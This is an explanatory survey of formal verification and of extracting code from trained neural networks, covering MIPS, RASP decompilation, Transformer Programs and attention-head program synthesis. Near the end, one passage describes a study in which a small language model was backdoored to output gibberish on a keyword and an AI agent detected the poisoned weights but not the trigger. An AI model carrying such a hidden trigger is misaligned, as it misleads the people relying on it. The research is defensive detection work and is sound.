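Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, helped develop one of the linear-bound methods that verifiers use. He argued in a 2025 position paper that formal methods belong at the foundation of safe AI. In the keynote *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) challenged the common view that they are "too rigid, complex, or unscalable" for frontier models. He listed certificates for two kinds of safety property, whether a model writes secure code and whether a conversation with it leads to catastrophic answers. These are much closer to what people fear from AI than properties about pixel brightness, and Singh says the guarantees generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

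Singh's group has obtained certificates for language models by sampling, but these are much weaker than a proof about every input. The researchers define a probability distribution over prompts or whole conversations, draw a limited number, and calculate a range that very probably contains the model's true failure rate. If 30 of 100 sampled conversations end with dangerous instructions, the failure rate for that distribution is between about 21% and 40%, with 95% confidence. Unlike a benchmark score, which describes a fixed list of questions, this range applies to everything the distribution can generate, which may be far more conversations than anyone could run. The method also needs no access to the weights, so it works on models of any size.

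A range like this can make a strong case against releasing a model, since a failure rate of at least 21% is alarming by itself. It is less useful for showing that a model is safe because, like any test on random samples, it can miss rare failures, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Some of the competition's tools also provide weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger networks. One of them, NNV, includes a statistical method for this reason, and its developers acknowledge that the method offers only probabilistic guarantees.

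Singh's certificates would therefore not satisfy Tegmark and Omohundro. But developers can apply them to a frontier model today, whereas nobody has extracted a program that could replace such a model. A company that must decide next month whether to release a model will learn more from a statistical certificate than from a plan to rewrite the model as code.

Other work that Singh described comes closer to a strict guarantee. It uses formal specifications to steer a model while it writes, so the output is certain to meet them. In a simple version, a filter blocks any token that would make a program ungrammatical. The guarantee holds however the network behaves, because it comes from the filter, which is ordinary code that someone can verify. Like a shield, the filter can enforce only rules that a program can check. It can ensure that the model's answer is a valid program, but not that the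 program does what the user wanted.

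## How is a program extracted from a trained network?

Tegmark's group built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) to turn small networks into Python programs. Researchers have gone further since Michaud and colleagues presented it in 2024, but it is still a good example of extraction because one can follow every stage by hand.

MIPS works on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, which needs different extraction methods. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a few numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Two functions define it:

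hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the item at step i, hᵢ is the hidden state and yᵢ is the output. Both f and g are small neural networks. The network can store information about earlier items only in h, so someone who can decode h and the rules for updating and reading it has recovered the algorithm.

### Finding a small network

A large network can solve a simple task in many redundant ways, so MIPS looks for the smallest one that works. Five whole numbers describe a candidate: the size of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. This allows about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks from simple to complex. It starts near the simple end and moves up the ranking in growing jumps. At each stop it trains five copies from different random weights. When one copy gets every example right in a test batch of 65,536, MIPS goes back down by repeated halving to look for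 a simpler network that also succeeds. (Halving can miss the smallest one, since a small network may succeed where a slightly larger one happened to fail.)

For binary addition, the search ended with two numbers in the hidden state and a single layer of four neurons in f, about 30 weights in total. The sizes often fit the task. For example, to repeat the number from k steps ago, a network needed k + 1 hidden numbers, one for the current number and one for each of the k before it. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one hidden number, and the most demanding needed 81.

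The network's output apparently only has to round to the right answer. For the task of returning 1 if either of two bits is 1, the search selected a purely linear network, which cannot compute that function exactly. Its reported test error matches outputs of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 for the four possible pairs of bits, which round to the correct answers of 0, 1, 1 and 1. The extracted program is more exact than the network because it returns only 0 or 1.

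In this stage, MIPS trains its own networks and picks the one that should be easiest to read. This makes the later stages much easier, but it differs from what Tegmark and Omohundro ultimately want, which is to extract knowledge from powerful models trained for performance.

### Rewriting the weights

Even the smallest network's weights usually look random. One reason is that very different weights can produce identical behaviour. Suppose the network is linear:

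hᵢ = W·hᵢ₋₁ + V·xᵢ

yᵢ = U·hᵢ

Doubling V and halving U doubles every number in the hidden state h but leaves every output the same. More generally, replacing h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, doesn't change the outputs as long as W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV and U becomes UA⁻¹. Training picks one of these infinitely many versions more or less by accident, and MIPS tries to convert it to a simpler one.

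MIPS does this in five steps, always in the same order. First, it rescales the hidden numbers to make the later calculations more stable. Second, it looks for coordinates in which each hidden number depends on as few others as possible (mathematicians call the result Jordan normal form). Third, it uses any remaining freedom in the choice of coordinates to simplify how the input enters. Fourth, it moves constants that have no effect on later steps out of the update rule. Finally, it rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. Unlike a change of coordinates, rounding alters the network slightly.

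The effect is easy to see in the programs for adding up the last five numbers in a list. Without the rewriting, MIPS produced a program with five variables and updates such as

next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480

With the rewriting, the program stores the newest number in the first variable, shifts the others along by one place, drops the oldest, and adds up all five. The program without the rewriting also gives the right sums, but it isn't readable. On some tasks, extraction succeeded only with the rewriting.

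### Four clusters and a table

The next stage turns the network into a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its input. The adder reads ten pairs of bits, so it could produce about 1.4 million hidden states, one for each possible sequence of one to ten pairs. In practice, the hidden states form four clusters, and MIPS treats each cluster as a single state.

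This step is much older than MIPS. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) trace it to work by C. Lee Giles and others in 1991 and 1992, who recovered the correct finite-state machines from networks trained on simple artificial languages. They also cite a 1996 proof by Mike Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns such a language must organise its hidden states to match a machine for it. So the clusters are to be expected, at least for tasks that a finite-state machine can do.

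Four clusters can store two bits, and there are 24 ways to assign the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to them. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. Here, that assignment makes one bit the digit to write down and the other the carry. Under some other assignments, the digit would be the exclusive-or of the two bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1), and the program would need an extra operation to output it.

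The number of assignments grows from 40,320 for three bits, which need eight clusters, to about 21 trillion for four bits, which need 16. This growth may partly explain why MIPS succeeded at checking whether the last two or three bits contained an odd number of 1s but failed at checking the last four, which requires at least 16 states.

With the clusters labelled, MIPS can list what the network does in every case. There are four states and four possible pairs of input bits, so the table has 16 rows. Each row records which state comes next. The previous digit turns out to make no difference, which leaves eight distinct cases. It also doesn't matter which of the three remaining bits (the carry and the two inputs) are 1, only how many:

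| Number of 1s among the carry and the two inputs | Digit to write | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

### From table to program

Although a table is already a kind of program, MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce it. For bits, it can always write a formula that lists every combination of inputs that gives 1. If the output depends only on how many inputs are 1, MIPS also writes the formula in terms of that count, then keeps the shortest version. In binary addition, the new carry is 1 when more than one of the three input bits is 1. The digit is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

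MIPS then puts the formulas into a standard Python loop. With the variables renamed and a redundant one removed, its adder looks like this:

```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for i in range(10):
        digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        digits.append(digit)
    return digits
```

The symbol ^ is Python's exclusive-or. The program expects the lowest bit first, so 6 starts 0, 1, 1, 0 and 7 starts 1, 1, 1, 0, with zeros after that. Here is how it adds them:

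| Column | Carry in | Bits | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2s | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4s | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8s | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the lowest bit first, the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 stand for 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. Engineers call the method a ripple-carry adder because it adds one column at a time and passes the carry to the next. Nobody gave MIPS the method or any examples of code. The network learned the method from lists of bits and their sums, and MIPS converted it into code.

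The extracted code isn't always this neat, and a correct program can be a poor explanation of the task. For the task of returning 1 when two bits are both 1, MIPS produced a program that stores two bits from one step to the next and updates one of them with a six-part condition. The program always gives the right answer, but the task needs no memory, and the expression "c and d" would have been enough.

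### What the Dafny proof covers

The researchers did the Dafny proof of the adder by hand. They translated the Python into Dafny and added the conditions and loop invariants that its automated prover needed. The main invariant is that the carry is 1 if both bits in the previous column were 1, or if exactly one was 1 and the digit written there was 0. The specification requires the program's output to equal the result of Dafny's built-in addition.

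The published proof applies only when both inputs have exactly ten bits, not to "any numbers whatsoever", as Tegmark said in his 2023 talk. It compares the program with ten-bit addition, which drops any carry out of the last column, so 1,023 + 1 = 0 counts as correct. There are only about a million (2²⁰) pairs of ten-bit numbers, so an ordinary laptop could have tested them all in seconds.

A more general proof isn't hard, however. Let S and T be the numbers formed by the first i bits of the two inputs, and R the number formed by the digits written so far. Then before and after every column

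S + T = R + 2ⁱ × carry

At the start, everything is zero. In each column, the old carry plus the two new bits equals the digit written plus twice the new carry, which holds in all four rows of the table (for instance, 3 = 1 + 2 × 1). Multiplying that by 2ⁱ and adding it to the equation gives the same equation for i + 1. So the method works for numbers of any length, provided the loop runs to the end of the list and the program returns the final carry. The extracted program does neither, because the training examples fixed its length at ten. A programmer can easily make both changes, which is an advantage of having code.

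The proof covers the Dafny translation, so a reader also has to trust that the translation matches the Python, which is easy to check for a dozen lines. The adder is the only extracted program for which the paper gives a proof, and the researchers wrote that such work should ideally be automatic. AI has since automated much of it. In his later talk, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

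### Whole numbers instead of bits

Clusters and tables are less practical when a network handles larger numbers. For example, to add the last two numbers in a list, where each can be anything from 0 to 99, a network needs to distinguish 10,000 situations. With 100 possible next inputs for each, the table would have a million rows. A formula can replace the table, but MIPS first has to find which whole numbers the hidden states represent.

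Hidden states that store whole numbers tend to sit on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched or slanted and often has gaps. Michaud and colleagues illustrate the one-dimensional case with hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and every other difference is also a multiple of 1.5. MIPS therefore takes 1.5 as the spacing and writes each value as

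1.5 × k + 0.2

with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for k = 3, which would be 4.7, never came up in the data, but the pattern shows where it belongs.

To find the spacing, MIPS uses Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which divides one number by another, then the divisor by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. This works with exact numbers but can fail when there are small errors. If the third value were 6.21 instead of 6.2, its distance from 3.2 would be 3.01, which is twice 1.5 with 0.01 left over. Since 1.5 is an exact multiple of 0.01, the method would give a spacing of 0.01. MIPS avoids this by treating small remainders as zero. The right threshold for "small" isn't known in advance, so MIPS tries many and keeps the lattice that gives the most compact description of the data, counting both the size of the whole numbers and the remaining errors. In two or more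 dimensions, it applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the lattice's cells.

A lattice has no natural zero or direction, which is why the program MIPS extracted for a running total looks odd. The program starts a variable at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs 884 minus the result. This is a roundabout way of adding, but it is easy to recognize as addition and would also be easy to verify automatically.

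Once the states are whole numbers, MIPS first checks whether a linear formula fits. If one does, it rounds the coefficients and stops. Otherwise, it tries every formula of up to six symbols, built from the variables, constants and ten operations such as addition, absolute value and remainder after division. It accepts the first that is exactly right on 100 data points. If it finds none, it inserts a placeholder and writes the program anyway. A failed extraction therefore still produces code that runs, and only testing reveals its wrong answers.

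### Thirty-two tasks out of 62

The researchers wrote the benchmark themselves, choosing tasks that a recurrent network should in principle be able to do. Each task is to turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. They dropped every task on which their networks failed to reach 100% accuracy, to measure extraction rather than learning. A score on this benchmark is therefore the success rate of extraction from networks that had already mastered their task. It does not measure how often training plus extraction would work on a new problem.

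MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, meaning it produced a program with 100% accuracy for each. The results depended heavily on the kind of formula the task needed.

| Formula | Tasks | Solved | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | Sum of the last five numbers | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Bits | 15 | 10 | Binary addition | Whether the last three bits alternate |
| Other whole-number formulas | 27 | 5 | Size of the change from the previous number | Addition in base 3 |
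| None expected to work | 2 | 0 | | Detecting palindromes |

The linear tasks are easy and rather alike. Fourteen of the 32 successes only repeat a recent item or add up recent numbers.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's most capable model in January 2024. It received example lists from the training data and had three attempts to find a formula and turn it into Python. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and both failed on 19. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's results look like luck, since it solved addition in base 6 but in no other base, and sums of the last four to seven numbers but not of the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could find programs that a language model missed, not to rank the two. Today's models are so much better at programming that the comparison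 is mainly of historical interest.

Addition shows how narrow the success was. MIPS extracted a perfect adder for base 2 but failed for every base from 3 to 7, although the method is the same one children learn for base 10. The base 3, 4 and 5 networks had zero measured test error and were barely larger than the binary one, so training wasn't the problem. Because base 3 digits are not bits, MIPS had to use its general search for formulas. The usual rule for the output digit is (carry + c + d) % 3, where % gives the remainder after division. This formula takes seven symbols, counting the three variables, the 3 and the three operations, but the search stops at six. The search therefore could not have found it, though the researchers don't give this as the reason for the failure.

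The limited vocabulary probably also explains why MIPS could not extract a program that reports the largest number seen so far, even though a network with one hidden number learned the task almost perfectly. The ten operations MIPS can use don't include taking the larger of two numbers, which is all the update requires.

### Noisy states and continuous values

Michaud and colleagues identify noise as one of the two main reasons MIPS fails. In one task, the network must subtract the absolute value of the previous number from the absolute value of the current one. Its hidden states lie close to a lattice but not exactly on it, so MIPS assigns the wrong whole number to a few of them. A person looking at the resulting table could guess the formula and dismiss the odd entries as errors, but MIPS accepts only a formula that fits every entry, so a few bad entries make it reject the right one. The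 researchers think training on a smaller range of numbers would probably help.

The other problem is that a recurrent network does not have to behave like a finite-state machine. It can store information in a quantity that varies continuously, and then there are no clusters or lattice points to find. This happened when the task was to report which number had appeared most often so far. The researchers suggest adding decimal variables to the extracted programs, but this would give up some of the exactness that makes extracted code attractive for verification.

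Results on addition modulo small numbers suggest that such problems appear quickly as tasks get harder. MIPS extracted the program for a running total modulo 3 but failed for modulo 4 through 8. The formula is equally short in every case, so the search limit can't explain the failures. The hidden states are a more likely cause, because the smallest network MIPS found for modulo 3 had one hidden number, while the one for modulo 8 had 67.

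The benchmark also leaves out facts, which a language model has in abundance. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of a large language model's weights would store facts, and that researchers would learn to separate these from the much smaller part that contains algorithms. The proofs would then be about the algorithms. MIPS could not test this prediction because all 62 of its tasks are pure algorithms that require no stored facts.

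### Later work on recurrent networks

Researchers have since improved on several of these steps. Ginn and colleagues trained recurrent networks on real and noisy language data, then extracted finite-state machines that, for example, turn "run" into "runs". For Cebuano, the extracted machine was as accurate as one written by hand, at 86.5%. For Tagalog, the extracted machine was only 38% accurate, compared with 78% for the handwritten one.

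In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do arithmetic by reading, writing and moving around a grid of symbols. For decimal addition, they used 250 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits. The rules they extracted provably match the schoolbook method for numbers of any length, a generality the ten-bit proof lacked, and they obtained similar proofs for multiplication. Their networks had more help than those in MIPS because the training data showed every step of each calculation. As with MIPS, the unconditional proofs apply only to what the researchers extracted. Proving the same of the trained networks requires further assumptions, which Papazov and colleagues support with experiments.

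## Has program extraction scaled beyond toy tasks?

Program extraction has moved beyond the small recurrent networks that MIPS handled, but it is still far from converting a whole language model. By late 2026, researchers could turn some small transformers entirely into code. In models with billions of weights, they had replaced only certain parts, with code that approximated the originals. Each result needs judging on the size of the network, the share of it that code replaces, how closely the code matches it, and whether anyone formally verified anything, because a result can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another.

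### Decompiling transformers into RASP

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough work on ordinary transformers. The researchers trained networks on 28 tasks, such as sorting numbers and checking brackets, and tried to translate each network into a variant of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The networks share GPT-2's design but have only one to four layers. They were trained in the usual way, with nothing added to make them readable.

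The RASP variant has four main operations. "Select" scores how strongly each position should draw on each earlier one, and "aggregate" uses those scores to average information from the earlier positions. An element-wise operation computes what a layer of neurons would compute at a single position. "Project" turns the result into scores for the possible next tokens. Every program starts with two variables, which hold the token at each position and the position's number.

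The translation is exact under one assumption. Before each layer, a transformer rescales the list of numbers at every token to a standard spread, a step known as layer normalisation. The amount of rescaling depends on the input, which makes the step awkward to express in a fixed program. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant γ′ can do the same job:

(x − x̄) / σ · γ + β  →  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

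Here x is the list, x̄ is its mean, σ is its spread, and γ and β are learned weights. If the two sides are equal, some RASP program gives exactly the network's output on every input, and the proof shows how to build it from the weights. In trained networks, the two sides are at best approximately equal.

The exact program is far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. The number of lines grows even faster, because attention compares variables in pairs. The program for a one-layer network has 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer network has 16,201,616. By the same count, the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

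Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection, then train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the network's. They prune whole groups of lines first, so they never have to write out the full program. Where they can, they then replace the remaining learned pieces with simple ones from a library, such as "find the position that holds the same token". Extraction counts as a success if, on at least 90% of randomly drawn inputs, the pruned program matches the network at every position that matters for the task. They keep the shortest program that passes.

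For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the result is three lines long. In slightly simplified notation:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selection scores, so it averages over all positions equally, which gives each character's share of the string. In "b a c a", the share of "a" is twice that of "b" or "c". The second line uses these shares as the scores for the answer, and the third turns the scores into probabilities, so "a" gets the highest probability. The one-layer network and the four-layer network with 16 million lines both reduced to equivalent three-line programs.

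Without human help, the method also recovered the induction head in a network that copies strings with no repeated tokens. But the program it recovered for sorting still calls a learned function, a small neural network that no library piece could replace. The researchers worked out what this function does by looking at twelve sample inputs. A proof about the program would have to account for that network.

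### Networks that resist extraction

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on the longer inputs.

| | Tasks | Network works on longer inputs | Extraction succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Simple artificial languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

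Extraction failed for all six of the networks that did not work on longer inputs. Using only the best network for each task makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. The researchers trained ten networks from different random weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks where extraction had worked, and it succeeded for 56 of the 80 networks. It worked for all ten networks that find the most frequent character, but for only one of the ten that count up from one number to another.

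A short RASP program applies the same rule at every position, so it should work as well on 150 tokens as on 50. A network that is perfect at 50 tokens but fails at 150 is evidently not running such a program, so there is no short program to extract. For example, two networks that copy strings were both perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens. On strings of more than 100, the smaller network, with two layers of one head, was right 99% of the time, while the larger one, with four layers of four heads, was never right. Extraction worked only on the smaller network. The larger one had presumably learned rules that hold only for particular lengths or positions. In networks like this, no constant could replace layer normalisation, and pruning removed little because so many connections mattered.

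Huang and colleagues tested whether extraction had failed because the program had to reproduce a failing network's erratic answers on long inputs. They took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and required the program to match them only at those lengths. Extraction succeeded for three of them. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once they simplified layer normalisation, so these networks gave correct answers by a method that was tangled even on familiar inputs.

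Good behaviour on long inputs doesn't guarantee that extraction will succeed either. Extraction failed for five of the networks for artificial languages, even though they generalised perfectly, because they relied on layer normalisation. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four or twelve deep, but not up to three.

Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a discovery about transformers, not a defect of the method. That is reasonable as science, but learning that a particular network contains no short program does not help a developer who needs to certify it. The developer also cannot tell from the network's answers whether it contains one. Shortly before the end of its training, the smaller copying network was right on 99.9% of strings up to 50 tokens and on 81% of the longest ones, but extraction still failed. The researchers have not tried the method on a language model.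 They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program because its training data are so varied, although it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Networks designed to become code

Researchers can design a network so that it can be converted into a program after training, rather than looking for a program inside an ordinary trained network. Dan Friedman and colleagues introduced one such design, Transformer Programs, in 2023. Each attention head copies or counts according to a rule, and each group of neurons acts as a lookup table, so the finished network translates directly into Python. Early in training, a head may blend several variables, but the training procedure gradually restricts it to one.

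Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks. They also checked some of the results on every permitted input up to a certain length, which is rare in this field. They did this either by running every case or by using Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

One program had to count how often each number occurs in a list. It got every answer right on the test sample, but the solver found an input on which it failed. Given seven copies of 4, the program answered six. The reason was visible in the code. The program counted to seven correctly, but "seven" was missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it. The researchers added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, all of which were correct on all 335,922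 lists of up to seven values drawn from six symbols. This guarantees that they are correct, but only on that small set of inputs.

Three of the nine tasks ended with a network with no known errors in the range checked. The checks found wrong answers for the other six. The best program for adding one- or two-digit numbers got only 76% of sums completely right, and even got a sum of two single digits wrong.

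The checking soon became slow as inputs got longer. For one task, the solver needed about 100 minutes to cover inputs of length seven. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. The researchers instead ran the program on every input, which is possible only when there are so few inputs.

Even with this design, the code may not match the network during training. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of sums right while it was still blending variables. The program that the researchers extracted at that point got 14.2% right.

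A program can be hard to understand even when each line is readable. The programs for ranking numbers by frequency each have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one of them returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke traced this error to a correct count of the 4s that lowered the score of the right answer more than that of the wrong one. They could explain particular mistakes this way, but they did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

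*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct successor to MIPS. It introduces the Discrete Transformer, a network designed for extraction. Each head must learn to copy a single number from one position, and each small group of neurons normally receives only two numbers. After training, software tests whether a head follows a simple rule, such as "copy the previous number" or "copy the largest of the last three". It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the output of each group of neurons, and works backwards from the network's output to assemble one Python program for the whole network.

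Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their programs reached 100% accuracy on 20 tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Their program for binary addition, the one task for which the MIPS team had proved its program correct, reached 99%. The new method also found formulas for five tasks with continuously varying quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. It thus handles more kinds of tasks, but not larger ones. Zhang and colleagues did not formally verify any of the programs. They note that tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as their inputs get longer.

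### Programs that imitate attention

Program extraction can be applied to much larger models if the code has to replace only part of the model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote programs for attention heads in four language models, the largest of which, Llama-3B, has about three billion parameters. For each head, they recorded how strongly it linked each token to the others in a collection of simple children's stories. They summarised these patterns in a prompt and asked a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the pattern. They then showed the language model where its function did best and worst, and let it revise the function once. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, cost about $150 in fees.

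The researchers score a program by adding up the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. A perfect prediction scores 100%. Suppose a head puts 70% of its attention on the first token, 20% on the second and 10% on the third, and a program predicts 100% on the first. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%.

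The paper's main text reports average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower averages, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. All of these figures use whichever program in the library fits each head best. For 99.9% of TinyLlama's heads, some other program did better than the one written for that head. With the programs written specifically for them, TinyLlama's heads averaged only 28%. Many of the best-fitting programs are very simple. A large share of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first token, so a program that always does so will score well on them.

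Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so a 16% rise would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of their heads replaced.

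These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much the heads contributed, so the researchers also deleted the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion did nearly as well as the programs until it had removed about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's. Part of the apparent success therefore comes from heads that the models hardly needed. But the choice of program for each head does matter, because programs of the wrong type did much worse than deletion, raising perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

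The programs replace only the attention patterns. They leave unchanged the weights that determine what information a head passes on from the tokens it attends to, as well as every layer of neurons. In GPT-2, about 14 million of the 124 million weights compute attention patterns, so replacing the patterns in a quarter of the heads replaces about 3% of the model. The programs may also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard English parser is a trained neural network. Nobody could prove much about the whole model's behaviour from this mixture of code and neural networks.

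### Formulas for internal representations

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, went up to 27 billion parameters by replacing something else, the list of numbers in which a network stores a sentence or other sequence. They propose that the network combines a vector for each element with a vector for the role it plays. In "cats chase dogs", the elements are the three words, and the roles are subject, verb and object. The formula is

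E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ stands for an element, rᵢ for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b stretch and shift the total into the form the network uses. Because each word comes with its role, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get different representations, which would not happen if one merely added up vectors for the words.

The researchers fitted the formula to a network's representations, fed its output into the rest of the network in place of the originals, and checked whether the answers changed. In small networks that copy, reverse or rearrange lists of up to six letters, the final answer was still entirely correct for an average of at least 97% of test lists in every combination of task and design. McCoy and colleagues report that the formula also closely approximates representations in seven large language models. When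 they edited these representations to move "clever" from one role to the other in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

This is good evidence that language models store some sentences in an orderly way, which would make extraction easier, but the result is not yet an extracted program. The sentences follow templates, the researchers have to propose the roles themselves, and the original network still does all the computation after the representation. McCoy and colleagues also state that they are describing the structure of the representations, not how the network computes them.

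### A perfect match on an untrained network

The closest match on record comes from *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Alan Turing Institute. The team gave two AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a network with 20,486 weights that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout. The agents could analyse the weights and read the game's code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Within about six minutes, each had written a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network had exactly the same average score.

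But GPT-6 Astra had written this network's weights directly, in a single reply, without any training. It had apparently started from a strategy that it could have written as code. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, and many of those are so large that the neurons act as on/off switches. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The agents were converting that strategy back into code. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) proposes that language models also started from strategies they could have coded when they wrote networks for unpublished games. A single step of ordinary training wiped out most of one such network's success, which suggests that these weights have little in common with those that training produces.

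The results were much weaker on trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games, two of which they had invented, and asked GPT-6 Astra to describe each game from the weights alone. It reliably identified where things were on the board, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows, but it mostly missed how the games worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found the nine holes but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when one of the player's actions is to whack them.

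The team also trained a small language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. GPT-6 Astra compared the weights of this model with those of a clean one, both with 190 million parameters, and identified the poisoned model in all ten attempts, but it never found the keyword. It could read files but not run code here, so an agent with better tools might do better. Still, a program extracted from the poisoned model would be dangerously wrong if it left out the keyword.

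### Sampled matches and equivalence

On the four counts, the results compare as follows.

| Work | Network | Replaced by code | Match | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS (2024) | Tiny recurrent networks | All of it | 100% on test data for 32 of 62 tasks | One program, for ten-bit addition |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small purpose-built transformers | All of it | 100% on test data for 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Nothing |
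| Lee, Oozeer and Quirke | Small purpose-built transformers | All of it | Varies; large losses in some conversions | Short inputs only, for 3 of 9 tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers with 1–4 layers | All of it, apart from some learned functions | At least 90% of sampled inputs, for 17 of 28 tasks | Nothing |
| Goworek and colleagues | 20,486 weights, written by an AI | All of it | All 49,189 states tested | Nothing |
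| Hayes and colleagues | Up to 3 billion parameters | Attention patterns in some heads | Average overlap of 61–79% in the three GPT-style models | Nothing |
| McCoy and colleagues | Up to 27 billion parameters | Representations of templated text | Approximate | Nothing |

As the networks get larger, code replaces a smaller share of them and matches the original less closely. None of the formal checks covers a standard transformer, even a tiny one.

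A proof about an extracted program carries over to the original network only if a second proof bounds how much the two can differ. Agreement on 90% of sampled inputs does not establish such a bound, and even a test with perfect agreement can miss rare failures. One of the networks that Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained to count numbers failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists. A test on 2,000 of those lists, chosen uniformly at random, would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

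The second proof may already be feasible for the Breakout network, which isn't much larger than the aircraft networks that verifiers now handle in seconds. But Goworek and colleagues report only tests. Nobody has a complete program to compare with a language model.

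## Does verifiable code lose accuracy compared with the network?

Tegmark and Omohundro write that replacing neural networks with verified software that "replicates their functionality" should not reduce performance. For accuracy, this is true by definition, because a program that does everything a network does is as accurate as the network. Their argument is about speed. They say that once someone has a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it as efficiently as a network can.

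For developers to have such software, a compact program as good as the network has to exist, someone has to be able to find it, and it has to be cheap enough to run and maintain that developers would choose it. The evidence on all three points varies greatly across kinds of task.

### Tables of data

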